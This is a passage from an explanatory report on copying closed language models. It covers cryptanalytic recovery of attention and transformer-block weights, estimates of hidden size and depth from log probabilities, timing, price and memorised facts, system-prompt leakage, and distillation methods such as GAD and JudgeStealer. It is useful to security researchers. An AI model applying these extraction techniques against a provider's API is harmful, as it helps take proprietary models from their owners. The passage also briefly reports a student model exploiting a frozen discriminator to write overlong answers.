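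Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a flaw in this result. The attack depends on observing each neuron switch on or off, but some neurons are almost always on. A single such neuron can stop the attack, and the chance of observing it switch off shrinks exponentially as the network gets deeper. Ito and colleagues got around part of the problem by recovering the missing weights from deeper layers. This limitation matters for chatbots because they have many layers and their answers are closer to labels than to exact scores.

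### Attention

Chatbots are far larger than the networks in these attacks, accept only tokens, and report their outputs with limited precision. When Carlini and colleagues attacked OpenAI's models in 2024, they named two further obstacles: language models use neurons other than ReLU, and they contain parts that no attack could handle, most importantly attention, which a transformer uses to mix information between tokens.

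Researchers have since overcome some of these obstacles. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extended the attacks to neurons with smooth activation functions such as GeLU, which have no kinks. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extended them to recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences. Several teams also worked out how to recover attention in 2026.

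An attention layer gives every token in the text a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to average the tokens' values. Most models do this several times in parallel, in units called heads. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed that a layer with one head is easy to recover, because very short inputs make softmax simple.

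Suppose that each token is a single number and that the layer has two unknown weights, $v$ for the values and $w$ for the scores. Token $x$ has the value $xv$, and its score is $xw$ times the last token. The copier first sends the single token 1. There is nothing to average, so the output is $v$, and if the layer returns 2, then $v = 2$. Next the copier sends the tokens 2 and 1, whose values are 4 and 2. If the layer gives a weight of $\alpha$ to the token 2, it returns $4\alpha + 2(1-\alpha) = 2 + 2\alpha$. An output of 3.46 means that $\alpha = 0.73$. With two tokens, softmax reduces to the formula for logistic regression, so

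$$w = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

When each token is a list of $d$ numbers, the same procedure takes $d$ queries to find the values and $d^2$ to find the scores. That would be about 17 million queries for one head in a model where $d$ is 4,096.

Several heads are harder, because the copier sees only the sum of their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that different weights can produce identical sums, so nobody can recover the originals in general. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, recovered a simplified equivalent instead, in which heads that always pay attention to the same tokens count as one. Their copier sends one token followed by $m$ copies of another. As $m$ grows, the first token has less influence on the output, and the rate at which it fades differs from head to head. After subtracting the output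 for the repeated token alone, the copier is left with

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \frac{c_k\, r_k}{m + r_k}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $r_k$ depends on how head $k$ scores the tokens and $c_k$ on their values. Measuring this sum for $2H$ different values of $m$ is enough to find every $r_k$ and $c_k$. Further queries show which results belong to the same head. The whole attack takes $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, assuming perfectly exact answers.

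For a layer with 6 heads and tokens of 8 numbers, which has only a few hundred weights, the formula gives 1,525 queries. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) attacked a layer of this size using ordinary computer arithmetic and recovered its weights to an accuracy of $2^{-51}$, close to the limit of that arithmetic.

### A complete transformer block

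A transformer is a stack of blocks. Half of each block is attention, and the other half is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The block also normalises the numbers (rescales them to a standard size) before each half, and afterwards adds the original input back to the result. Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered all of these parts together in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (2026). The copier saw only the block's output for the last token and could not examine the halves separately.

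The difficulty is that the feed-forward network receives the output of an attention layer that the copier doesn't know yet. Zheng and colleagues used special inputs to separate the two:

1. The copier sends sequences that end in a token made entirely of zeros. All the scores are then zero, so attention takes a plain average, and the copier can work out the combined effect of the heads on the values.
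2. The copier sends single tokens. With one token to attend to, the output of attention follows from step 1. The copier therefore knows exactly what enters the feed-forward network and can solve for its weights.
3. With the feed-forward network solved, the copier works backwards from the block's output to the output of attention. One answer may not settle this, so the copier also sends the same sequence with every number negated. Longer sequences then separate the heads.
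4. The copier adjusts all the recovered weights together until the copy matches the answers already collected.

The team tested this on blocks of five sizes, in 72 runs, and every run succeeded. The largest block had 1,049,088 parameters. It used SwiGLU, a type of feed-forward network in which one set of neurons scales the output of another. A ReLU version had 788,224. The error depended mostly on how precisely the target did its arithmetic:

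| Number format of the target | Bits per number | Largest relative error in the copy's output |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 2.20 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 32 | 5.49 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 16 | 1.07 × 10⁻³ |
| BF16 | 16 | 8.16 × 10⁻³ |

The results in the 16-bit formats are the most relevant, since companies rarely run large models at higher precision. An error of 0.8% in one block's output is small, but individual neurons were less exact. In the largest ReLU block in BF16, the worst neuron was about 3% off. The team attacked single blocks, so we don't know from these experiments how such errors would build up over dozens of them.

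The smallest ReLU block needed 5.8 queries per parameter, but the largest blocks needed only 0.26 to 0.47. Less than one query per parameter can be enough because each answer is a list of numbers. In the attack on the million-parameter block that used the fewest queries, 268,088 queries returned 256 numbers each, or about 65 numbers per parameter. An attack that received only one number per query would look much less efficient.

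All the targets had random weights, and none came from a trained language model. They also lacked positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens. Zheng and colleagues leave positional encodings and stacks of several blocks to future work.

At almost the same time, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered transformers with more than one layer in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers*. Zheng and colleagues describe the attack as separating the layers by scaling the inputs up and down. It handles positional encodings if the copier knows them. But the copier sees the final internal list of numbers for every token, and the target calculates with 128-bit numbers, eight times as long as those a typical deployed model uses. The models were also small and synthetic.

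### How far this is from a deployed chatbot

These attacks assume that the copier knows the architecture, down to the number of heads and the width of every layer. Providers of closed models keep those figures secret. A copier might estimate some of them or try several possibilities, so this is probably the easiest assumption to relax.

A bigger problem is that Zheng and colleagues let the copier send any list of numbers as a token, while API customers can choose only from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's numbers in a table that customers can't see. That table is unlikely to contain a token whose numbers are all zero, or an exact negative for each token. Customers also can't directly set the input to any block after the first, because each later block receives the previous block's output.

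The outputs are even further from what the attacks need. In the experiments, the copier reads all the numbers that leave the block. In a chatbot, the final block's numbers go through the last matrix and softmax, and then the software draws one token at random. A copier could estimate each token's probability by asking the same question many times and counting how often the token appears, but this is very slow. If the true probability is 50%, it takes about 250,000 samples to get within roughly a tenth of a percentage point, and each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many.

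A model's weights are much easier to recover when the customer can see the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, studied systems that show the customer these values in shuffled order. They undid the shuffling and recovered close approximations of the weights of two real, trained language models, GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, for about $1 in queries. This suggests that a chatbot's weights are protected mainly because customers see so little of its calculation.

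### Two illustrative calculations

Two rough calculations illustrate the scale for an imaginary model with a trillion ($10^{12}$) parameters. Neither describes a working attack.

Zheng and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter. At that ratio, copying a model with a trillion parameters would take 260 to 470 billion queries, or 8 to 15 years at a thousand queries per second. The ratio might well be lower for a larger model, since it fell as the blocks grew. But the calculation assumes that the attack works on a deep stack of blocks and that every query returns a full list of internal numbers, which no commercial API provides.

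The other asks how much text could hold that many weights. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights take up 16 trillion bits. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, one token can carry at most $\log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17.6$ bits, so the minimum is

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}}{17.6} \approx 9 \times 10^{11} \text{ tokens}$$

That is about 7 million answers of 128,000 tokens, the longest that GPT-6 Astra can give. The true number would be far higher, because a token carries 17.6 bits only if all 200,000 possible tokens are equally likely, and most words in ordinary text are easy to guess from the ones before. Much of the remaining variation comes from the random draw and contains no information about the weights. But a copier may not need all 16 bits of every weight, as Sella Nevo argued.

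A popular chatbot could produce 900 billion tokens of text. Nevo estimates that ChatGPT's answers came to at least 100 billion bits a day, so 16 trillion bits would take about 160 days at that rate. The number of bits needed therefore doesn't rule out recovery, although no single customer could collect that much text unnoticed.

A copier has no way to get from the text back to the weights. The known attacks all find inputs for which a complicated network becomes simple, such as a kink, a single token or a row of zeros, and then read off precise numbers. Nobody has found a way to do this with ordinary tokens and sampled text. Someone still might, because attention, normalisation and the adding back of inputs all defeated the attacks of 2024 but no longer prevent attacks on small models. For now, the only practical way to fit a large model to another model's text is to train it, which finds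 weights that behave similarly but not the original ones.

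## What can outsiders learn about a closed model's size and design?

Nobody knows how to work out a chatbot's weights from its answers, but its answers, response times and price give clues to how many weights it has. For open-weight models, whose sizes are public, estimates based on these clues are usually within a factor of two or three of the true size. For closed models, there is almost nothing to check the estimates against, and two methods can give sizes for the same model that differ by a factor of ten or more.

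### Width from single log probabilities

The 2024 attacks found a model's hidden dimension by counting the independent patterns in its logits, but they needed the logit bias setting, which providers have since restricted. NightVision, an attack by Ellis and colleagues, works without that setting, using only the log probability of the token the model outputs.

If a copier sends the same prompt many times, the random draw produces different tokens, each with its own log probability, which gradually fill in the list of scores for that prompt. But the lists for different prompts have to cover the same tokens. If one prompt has produced tokens 1, 2, 3 and 5, and another has produced 2, 3, 4 and 5, the copier can use only 2, 3 and 5. To measure a hidden dimension of 4,096, the copier needs at least 4,096 prompts and at least 4,096 tokens that have appeared under every prompt.

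Ordinary prompts don't work well because a few likely tokens come up again and again. NightVision instead uses strings the model has probably never seen in training, with characters such as emoji, Braille, Arabic and mathematical symbols, and raises the temperature to 2. This spreads the probability over many more tokens. The program then drops the prompts and tokens that leave too many gaps in the table of results, looks for the point where the patterns in the remaining table become negligible, and rounds the result to a multiple of 128.

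Ellis and colleagues tested this on 32 open-weight models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, but by only 9% for mixtures of experts. They were exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The worst estimates, for some dense models (those that use all their weights for every token), were off by 49% to 64%, possibly because the budget ran out before all the patterns had appeared.

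For models with billions of parameters, NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens, and the median was about 400 billion. Nearly all of these are input tokens, because each request returns a single token. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) listed July prices of $2 per million input tokens for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, and $5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At those prices, 200 billion tokens would cost $400,000 with Grok and $1 million with Claude, and the median budget would cost twice as much. By comparison, Carlini and colleagues paid at most $800 in 2024 to find a model's hidden dimension.

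The number of requests is another obstacle. In the largest runs, the team drew a million samples per prompt, or 20 billion requests for 20,000 prompts. At a thousand requests per second, that would take almost eight months. The attack also fails if the API returns no log probabilities, as with GPT-6 Astra. The team did not try it on any closed model.

### Depth from response times

NightVision estimates a model's depth from the time it takes to start answering. Before it can output anything, a model has to process the whole prompt. With very long prompts, attention takes up most of this time, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the prompt then roughly quadruples the work. Ellis and colleagues use the formula

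$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where $T$ is the response time, $L$ the number of layers, $\ell$ the length of the prompt and $d$ the hidden dimension. They find $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by timing open-weight models. Suppose that an unknown model is as wide as a known model with 32 layers, but its response time rises 1.5 times as steeply with $\ell^2$. It then has about 48 layers. The timing takes only about 10 million tokens, or $20 to $50 at the prices above.

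Width and depth together give a rough parameter count. For a model with the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the formula is approximately

$$P \approx 2Vd + 13Ld^2$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The first term covers the table that turns tokens into numbers and the output projection matrix, and the second covers the layers. With 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the terms come to 1 billion and 7 billion, which matches the 8 billion in the model's name.

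For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, even though the team supplied the true hidden dimension. In a test that used NightVision's own estimates of the hidden dimension, the average error was about 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. For smaller models, errors often exceeded 100%. A provider's chips and software also affect the timing, and the team did not test the method across different commercial set-ups.

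The formula also assumes that response time grows with the square of the prompt's length, which may no longer be true of some closed models. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* describes September 2026 tests that timed two OpenAI and two Anthropic models on prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt delayed GPT-5.6 Terra's answer by 0.07 seconds, while adding them to a million-token prompt delayed it by 0.22 seconds. For Claude Sonnet 5, the delay was 0.13 seconds at both lengths. Claude Opus 5's results were noisier but also fitted a straight line. GPT-6 Astra later showed the same upward curve as GPT-5.6.

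Epoch AI concluded that this comparison of every token with all the earlier ones, known as full attention, accounts for much less of the work in Claude than in GPT. Someone who applied NightVision's formula to Claude Sonnet 5 would find almost no growth with $\ell^2$ and wrongly conclude that the model had hardly any layers. Epoch AI needed only 262 requests for the four models, so a broad difference in design is much cheaper to detect than an exact dimension. But the timings don't show which design Anthropic uses. Open-weight models achieve similar savings in several ways, such as limiting attention to selected tokens or to the most recent ones.

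### Size from price and speed

To generate each token, a chip has to read the weights it needs from memory, so smaller models are generally faster and cheaper to run. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) uses price and speed to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with $30 and at most about 55 tokens per second for the older GPT-4 Turbo. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens.

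Erdil compared these figures with the calculated cost of running GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip per hour. The comparison suggested that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or about 200 billion parameters if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, which suggested that it had about 400 billion parameters.

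OpenAI has not confirmed the size of GPT-4, so any error in the assumed size carries over to the estimate for GPT-4o. Prices also include a profit margin that outsiders can only guess, and better software or lower numerical precision can speed up a model without reducing its number of parameters.

### Size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from the obscure facts it can recall, without relying on hardware or prices. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened by reasoning, so to answer reliably it must have the year stored in its weights. If the museum could have opened in any of 500 years, the answer carries $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits of information. Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter, so each such date takes up about 2 to 5 parameters. A model that stored a billion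 of these dates would need at least 2 billion parameters.

Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many are about when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li put these questions to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and plotted their scores against their sizes. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Size, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2$ = 0.910). For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token.

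To estimate a closed model's size, Li reads the line in the other direction. This makes the method sensitive to small errors, because one percentage point changes the estimated size by about 16%. Li checked the accuracy by leaving out each open-weight model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 86% were within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for an estimate of 1 trillion parameters it runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. Some estimates were further off, such as 490 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

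Refusals make a model look smaller than it is because they earn no points. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. The newer model's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which on Li's line would make it more than 20 times smaller. More likely, Anthropic had trained it to be more cautious. The estimates for Claude Opus likewise fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li treats the estimates for such cautious models as lower bounds.

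The estimates depend just as much on the scoring rules. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two main problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the answer key. Li also deducted points for wrong answers, but the code replaced any negative score for a tier with zero, which contradicted the paper. Small models guess a lot, so this raised their scores and flattened the line relating score to size, making each extra point imply a bigger jump in size. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion.

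Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models. A revised version in July dropped the deductions and 89 of the questions, and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because Li had very few open-weight models with a trillion or more parameters to calibrate with.

Musk's comments about Grok allow a rare check of the method. He said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That gives the two older models 3 trillion each. Li's estimates are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, about a third too low, but 3 trillion is well within the interval.

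### Size from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also measures how much a model has memorized, but uses texts that almost every model was trained on. The 37 texts include *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model receives a fragment of 4 to 24 words and has to supply the next word. Larger models get more of these right.

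Nikolić combined each model's results into a single number and fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, the estimate of its size was always within a factor of two of the true size. The test takes 123,000 short prompts and a few million tokens, which would cost tens of dollars at Opus 4.8's prices.

The test works less well for mixtures of experts, whose size it tends to underestimate. It estimated 667 billion parameters for Kimi K2.5 and 198 billion for MiMo-V2-Pro, two Chinese models that each have a trillion. Since a closed model might be a mixture of experts, Nikolić reports only a lower bound for each one. This is either half the estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the closed model clearly outperforms, whichever is higher. For 16 open-weight mixtures of experts, the bound ranged from 11%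 to 86% of the true size. The test also requires a model that can answer without reasoning first, which rules out GPT-6 Astra.

### How well the estimates agree

Both memory tests cover several of the same closed models. The figures below are in billions of parameters. The second-column figure for GPT-4o comes from placing its published score of 65.4% on Li's line.

| Model | Li's estimate | 90% interval | Nikolić's estimate, if dense | Nikolić's lower bound |
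|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 390 | 120–1,200 | 139 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 | 677–6,900 | 122 | 111 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,100 | 334–3,400 | 163 | 111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 | 240–2,500 | 563 | 405 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,600 | 503–5,100 | 866 | 433 |

The estimates for GPT-4o are the most encouraging. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters, based on price and speed, lies between the other two, and a true size of 200 to 400 billion would fit all three methods. The estimates for the two Claude models are also within a factor of two of each other.

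Li's and Nikolić's estimates of GPT-4.1's size differ by a factor of 18. Li's test estimates that GPT-4.1 is larger than Claude Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's estimates that Opus is seven times larger than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may be a mixture of experts that uses only a small fraction of its weights at a time, which would lower Nikolić's estimate much more than Li's. How often each model guesses probably matters too, because some guesses earn points by luck. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer one of Li's harder questions correctly, it had nearly always guessed, whereas Claude models had usually declined to answer.

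None of Li's estimates falls below Nikolić's lower bound, so the two sets of figures don't strictly contradict each other. They support rough estimates, such as between several hundred billion and a few trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, but don't show which company has the larger model.

### Which model is behind a service

When a start-up sells a chatbot under its own name, for example, an outsider can use a tool called LLMmap to identify the underlying model from its answers. The tool tells 42 versions apart with more than 95% accuracy, according to Li, but it can't estimate the size of an unfamiliar model. Li also cites a study of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, and detecting this took only about ten samples per prompt.

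Mistakes can reveal whether two models are related. There are many ways to be wrong about the founding year of an obscure museum, so two independently trained models rarely give the same wrong year. Li measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both missed questions about obscure facts. For models from different companies, the median was zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro agreed 56% of the time, which suggests that they share underlying weights. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 agreed less than 10% of the time, so OpenAI probably retrained the model or changed it substantially.

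If models from two companies often make the same mistakes, it could be a sign that one company trained its model on the other's answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 8 of the 21 questions that both got wrong. But Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so some would match closely by chance, and two models can also learn the same error from the same web page. Li considers the numbers too small to rule out an innocent explanation.

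### System prompts and memorised text

Some users have gotten chatbots to repeat their system prompts, which contain the developer's instructions. A model receives these instructions and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in current models strictly separates the two, as Zhou and colleagues explain. They add that developers increasingly treat these prompts as intellectual property. A competitor can learn from a leaked prompt how a product should behave and which tools it can call, and can give the same instructions to its own model. But the prompt doesn't reveal the original model's weights or training, and a weaker model may not be able to follow it.

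Researchers have also recovered pieces of training data from commercial models. A long passage that a model recites word for word was almost certainly in its training data, perhaps many times over. But outsiders can learn little from it about the rest of the data, or about how the company filtered and mixed it. Famous texts are especially uninformative because everyone trains on them. Nikolić found that the order of 37 texts, from easiest to hardest to complete, was nearly the same across 56 models, with an average correlation of 0.91.

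### What a competitor gains

A competitor that paid for all of these measurements could build an untrained model of roughly the same shape, but it could get a better blueprint for free from an open-weight model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has released the weights of V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, also Chinese, use one layer of full attention for every three layers of a kind that needs less computation, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its exact dimensions and its trained weights. NightVision's estimates of the hidden dimension, by comparison, are off by an average of 23%. With an error that size, an estimate of 8,192 would mean a true value of roughly 6,700 or 10,600.

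Size estimates may be more useful to a rival's business planners than to its engineers, because a model's size largely determines how much computing power and memory it needs, and so how far its owner could cut prices. The response times are useful to engineers too, since they suggest that Anthropic has found a way to process very long prompts without the usual slowdown. The rival's engineers could then try the published techniques that have this effect.

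But models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. Li found that open-weight models of a given size improved by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The gains came from better training and finer details of design, which an estimate of width, depth and parameter count doesn't capture.

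## How does training on a model's answers copy its abilities?

Distillation adjusts the student model's weights until it gives high probability to what the teacher model would write. How much ability this copies depends on what the copier gets from the teacher. The student learns the most per token from the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token, but providers of closed models rarely reveal them. Finished answers are easy to collect, but students trained on them in 2023 learned mainly to sound like ChatGPT. Students gain much more ability from written-out reasoning. In January 2025, training on only 1,000 worked solutions raised a student's score on a hard mathematics contest from about a quarter of the problems to half.

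### Learning from full probabilities

A copier who can see the teacher's whole list of next-token probabilities can train the student to reproduce it, a method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. The usual measure of how far apart the two lists are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's. The divergence is zero if the lists are identical. Training adds up the divergence over every position in the text and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total.

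Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is then

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.18$$

Training pushes each of the student's logits up or down in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's, so A's logit goes up by 0.3, B's goes down by 0.2 and C's goes down by 0.1. A single step moves all three in the right direction.

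This method needs a teacher and student with the same vocabulary, so it can fail even when the teacher's weights are public.

### Learning from text

In 2016, Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush trained students on the teacher's text alone. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the student minimises

$$-\ln q(y\mid x) = -\sum_t \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

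If the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 to the three tokens of a short answer, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1, and the loss is 2.3. Training raises that probability, which lowers the loss. Base models learn from web pages by the same calculation. *SODA* (2026) calls training on a model's answers in this way the dominant method of distilling a model that returns only text, and the makers of Alpaca and Vicuna used it.

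The text tells the student much less than the full list does. In the three-token example, the teacher draws one token and the copier sees only that token:

| Token | Push from the full list | Push if the teacher draws A | If it draws B | If it draws C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

One time in five the teacher draws B. Training then pushes the student towards a token whose probability is already too high and away from the one that should be more likely. Over many draws these errors cancel out, and the average push equals the one from the full list. But to measure C's 10% to within about one percentage point, the copier would need some 900 draws from the same position. In a long answer it usually gets only one, because two answers rarely begin with the same hundred words. The student therefore has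 to combine what it learns from similar passages, which is easier for a model already trained on the language and the subject.

### Why imitation breaks down on the student's own mistakes

During this kind of training, the student only continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake at one step in a hundred, it has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred-step solution without one. After the first mistake, it may be in a situation that never appeared in the teacher's text. It has few examples of how to recover, so one mistake tends to lead to more.

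On-policy methods instead train the student on its own answers to questions, using the teacher's probabilities to identify tokens the teacher would have been unlikely to produce. These methods often swap the two models in the formula and minimise $D(q\,\|\,p)$. The swapped formula penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, rather than for missing anything the teacher might write.

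The difference matters when the student is too small to copy everything. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* with a toy teacher that picks numbers from 0 to 9. The teacher's probabilities have several separate peaks, but the student can form only one. Plain imitation spread the student's guesses over all the numbers, including ones the teacher seldom picked. Their on-policy method concentrated the guesses in a region the student could match.

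Ordinary on-policy training needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which closed models don't provide. Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research developed a version that needs only the teacher's finished answers.

### Training against a discriminator

Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), adds a second model, called the discriminator, that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a score, $D$. For a teacher's answer $y_t$ and a student's answer $y_s$ to the same question, the discriminator minimises

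$$-\ln \sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(y_s)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if it scores the teacher's answer one point higher than the student's, and 1.31 if it scores the student's answer one point higher.

The student treats the score as a reward. It writes eight answers to each question, and the software compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

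Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. As the student improves, the discriminator keeps training on its latest answers and has to find subtler differences. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps and began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The method also needs a warm-up round of plain imitation, because without it the discriminator could tell the two models apart too easily for its scores to be of much use.

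A later paper explains why such a score can stand in for the missing probabilities. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that an ideal discriminator's score is

$$D(x,y) = \ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a question. Suppose there are two possible kinds of answer. The teacher gives the first kind 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time. The first kind then scores $\ln 4 - \ln\tfrac14 \approx 2.77$ points more than the second, so the student learns to give it more often. The discriminator thus estimates from text alone the ratio that a copier with full access could simply calculate.

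Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 questions from real chatbot users and trained five open-weight students. Training the largest took about 30 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly $1,400 at $3 per chip per hour, not counting the fees for the answers. GPT-4o then graded answers to 500 held-out questions:

| Model | Before distillation | Plain imitation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
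| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | – | – |

The 14-billion-parameter student scored slightly higher than its teacher. But it had scored 50.0 before training on any of GPT-5-Chat's answers, so the test barely distinguished a small open-weight model from a leading closed one and can't show that the student acquired GPT-5-Chat's abilities. The student's answers also grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, compared with the teacher's 329, and graders may reward length. In nearly all comparisons, people preferred GAD's answers to those from plain imitation more than half the time, so the method does seem to improve chat answers.

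The students trained by plain imitation shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD student did, but got lower grades. On three other sets of questions, plain imitation sometimes left the students worse than they were before training. The imitation models of 2023 had similar results.

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues at Meta improved on GAD by mixing the student's earlier answers into the discriminator's training, so that it can still detect mistakes the student has temporarily stopped making. With the same GPT-5-Chat answers, this gained a further 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points across three graders, again in tests of judged chat.

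GAD does less well when data is scarce and the tests have right answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six copying methods in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, using the same teacher (Llama 3.3 70B), the same student (Llama 3.1 8B) and 1,000 queries for each. Plain imitation averaged 61.1% over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and GAD averaged 55.8%. GAD had the best score in school mathematics, 86.1% against 84.8%, but scored only 35.1% on a broad test of academic subjects, where plain imitation reached 58.6%. Its answers were also far more repetitive. A thousand queries, a two-hundredth of what Chi and colleagues used, may be too few to train a good discriminator.

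### The teacher as grader

A copier can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards. The student then gets feedback on its own mistakes, but each grade requires a query. GAD's student wrote eight answers to each of 200,000 questions and went through the questions twice, so grading them all with GPT-5-Chat would have taken 3.2 million queries.

It would be cheaper to copy the grader first. Sun and colleagues' JudgeStealer, described in August 2026, has the original grader score several answers to the same question from 1 to 10. If three answers get 8, 6 and 3, the copier has a ranking and three comparisons without further queries. The scores agreed with the original's direct comparisons about 89% of the time, so using them instead loses little information. The program also picks questions on which the copy's judgments are uncertain or that reveal its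 biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

The copies were small models of one to two billion parameters. These are the results for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, on one of the two sets of questions that Sun and colleagues used:

| Original grader | Score within one point | Picks the same better answer | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.0% | 78.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
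| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.3% | 87.0% | 71.7% |

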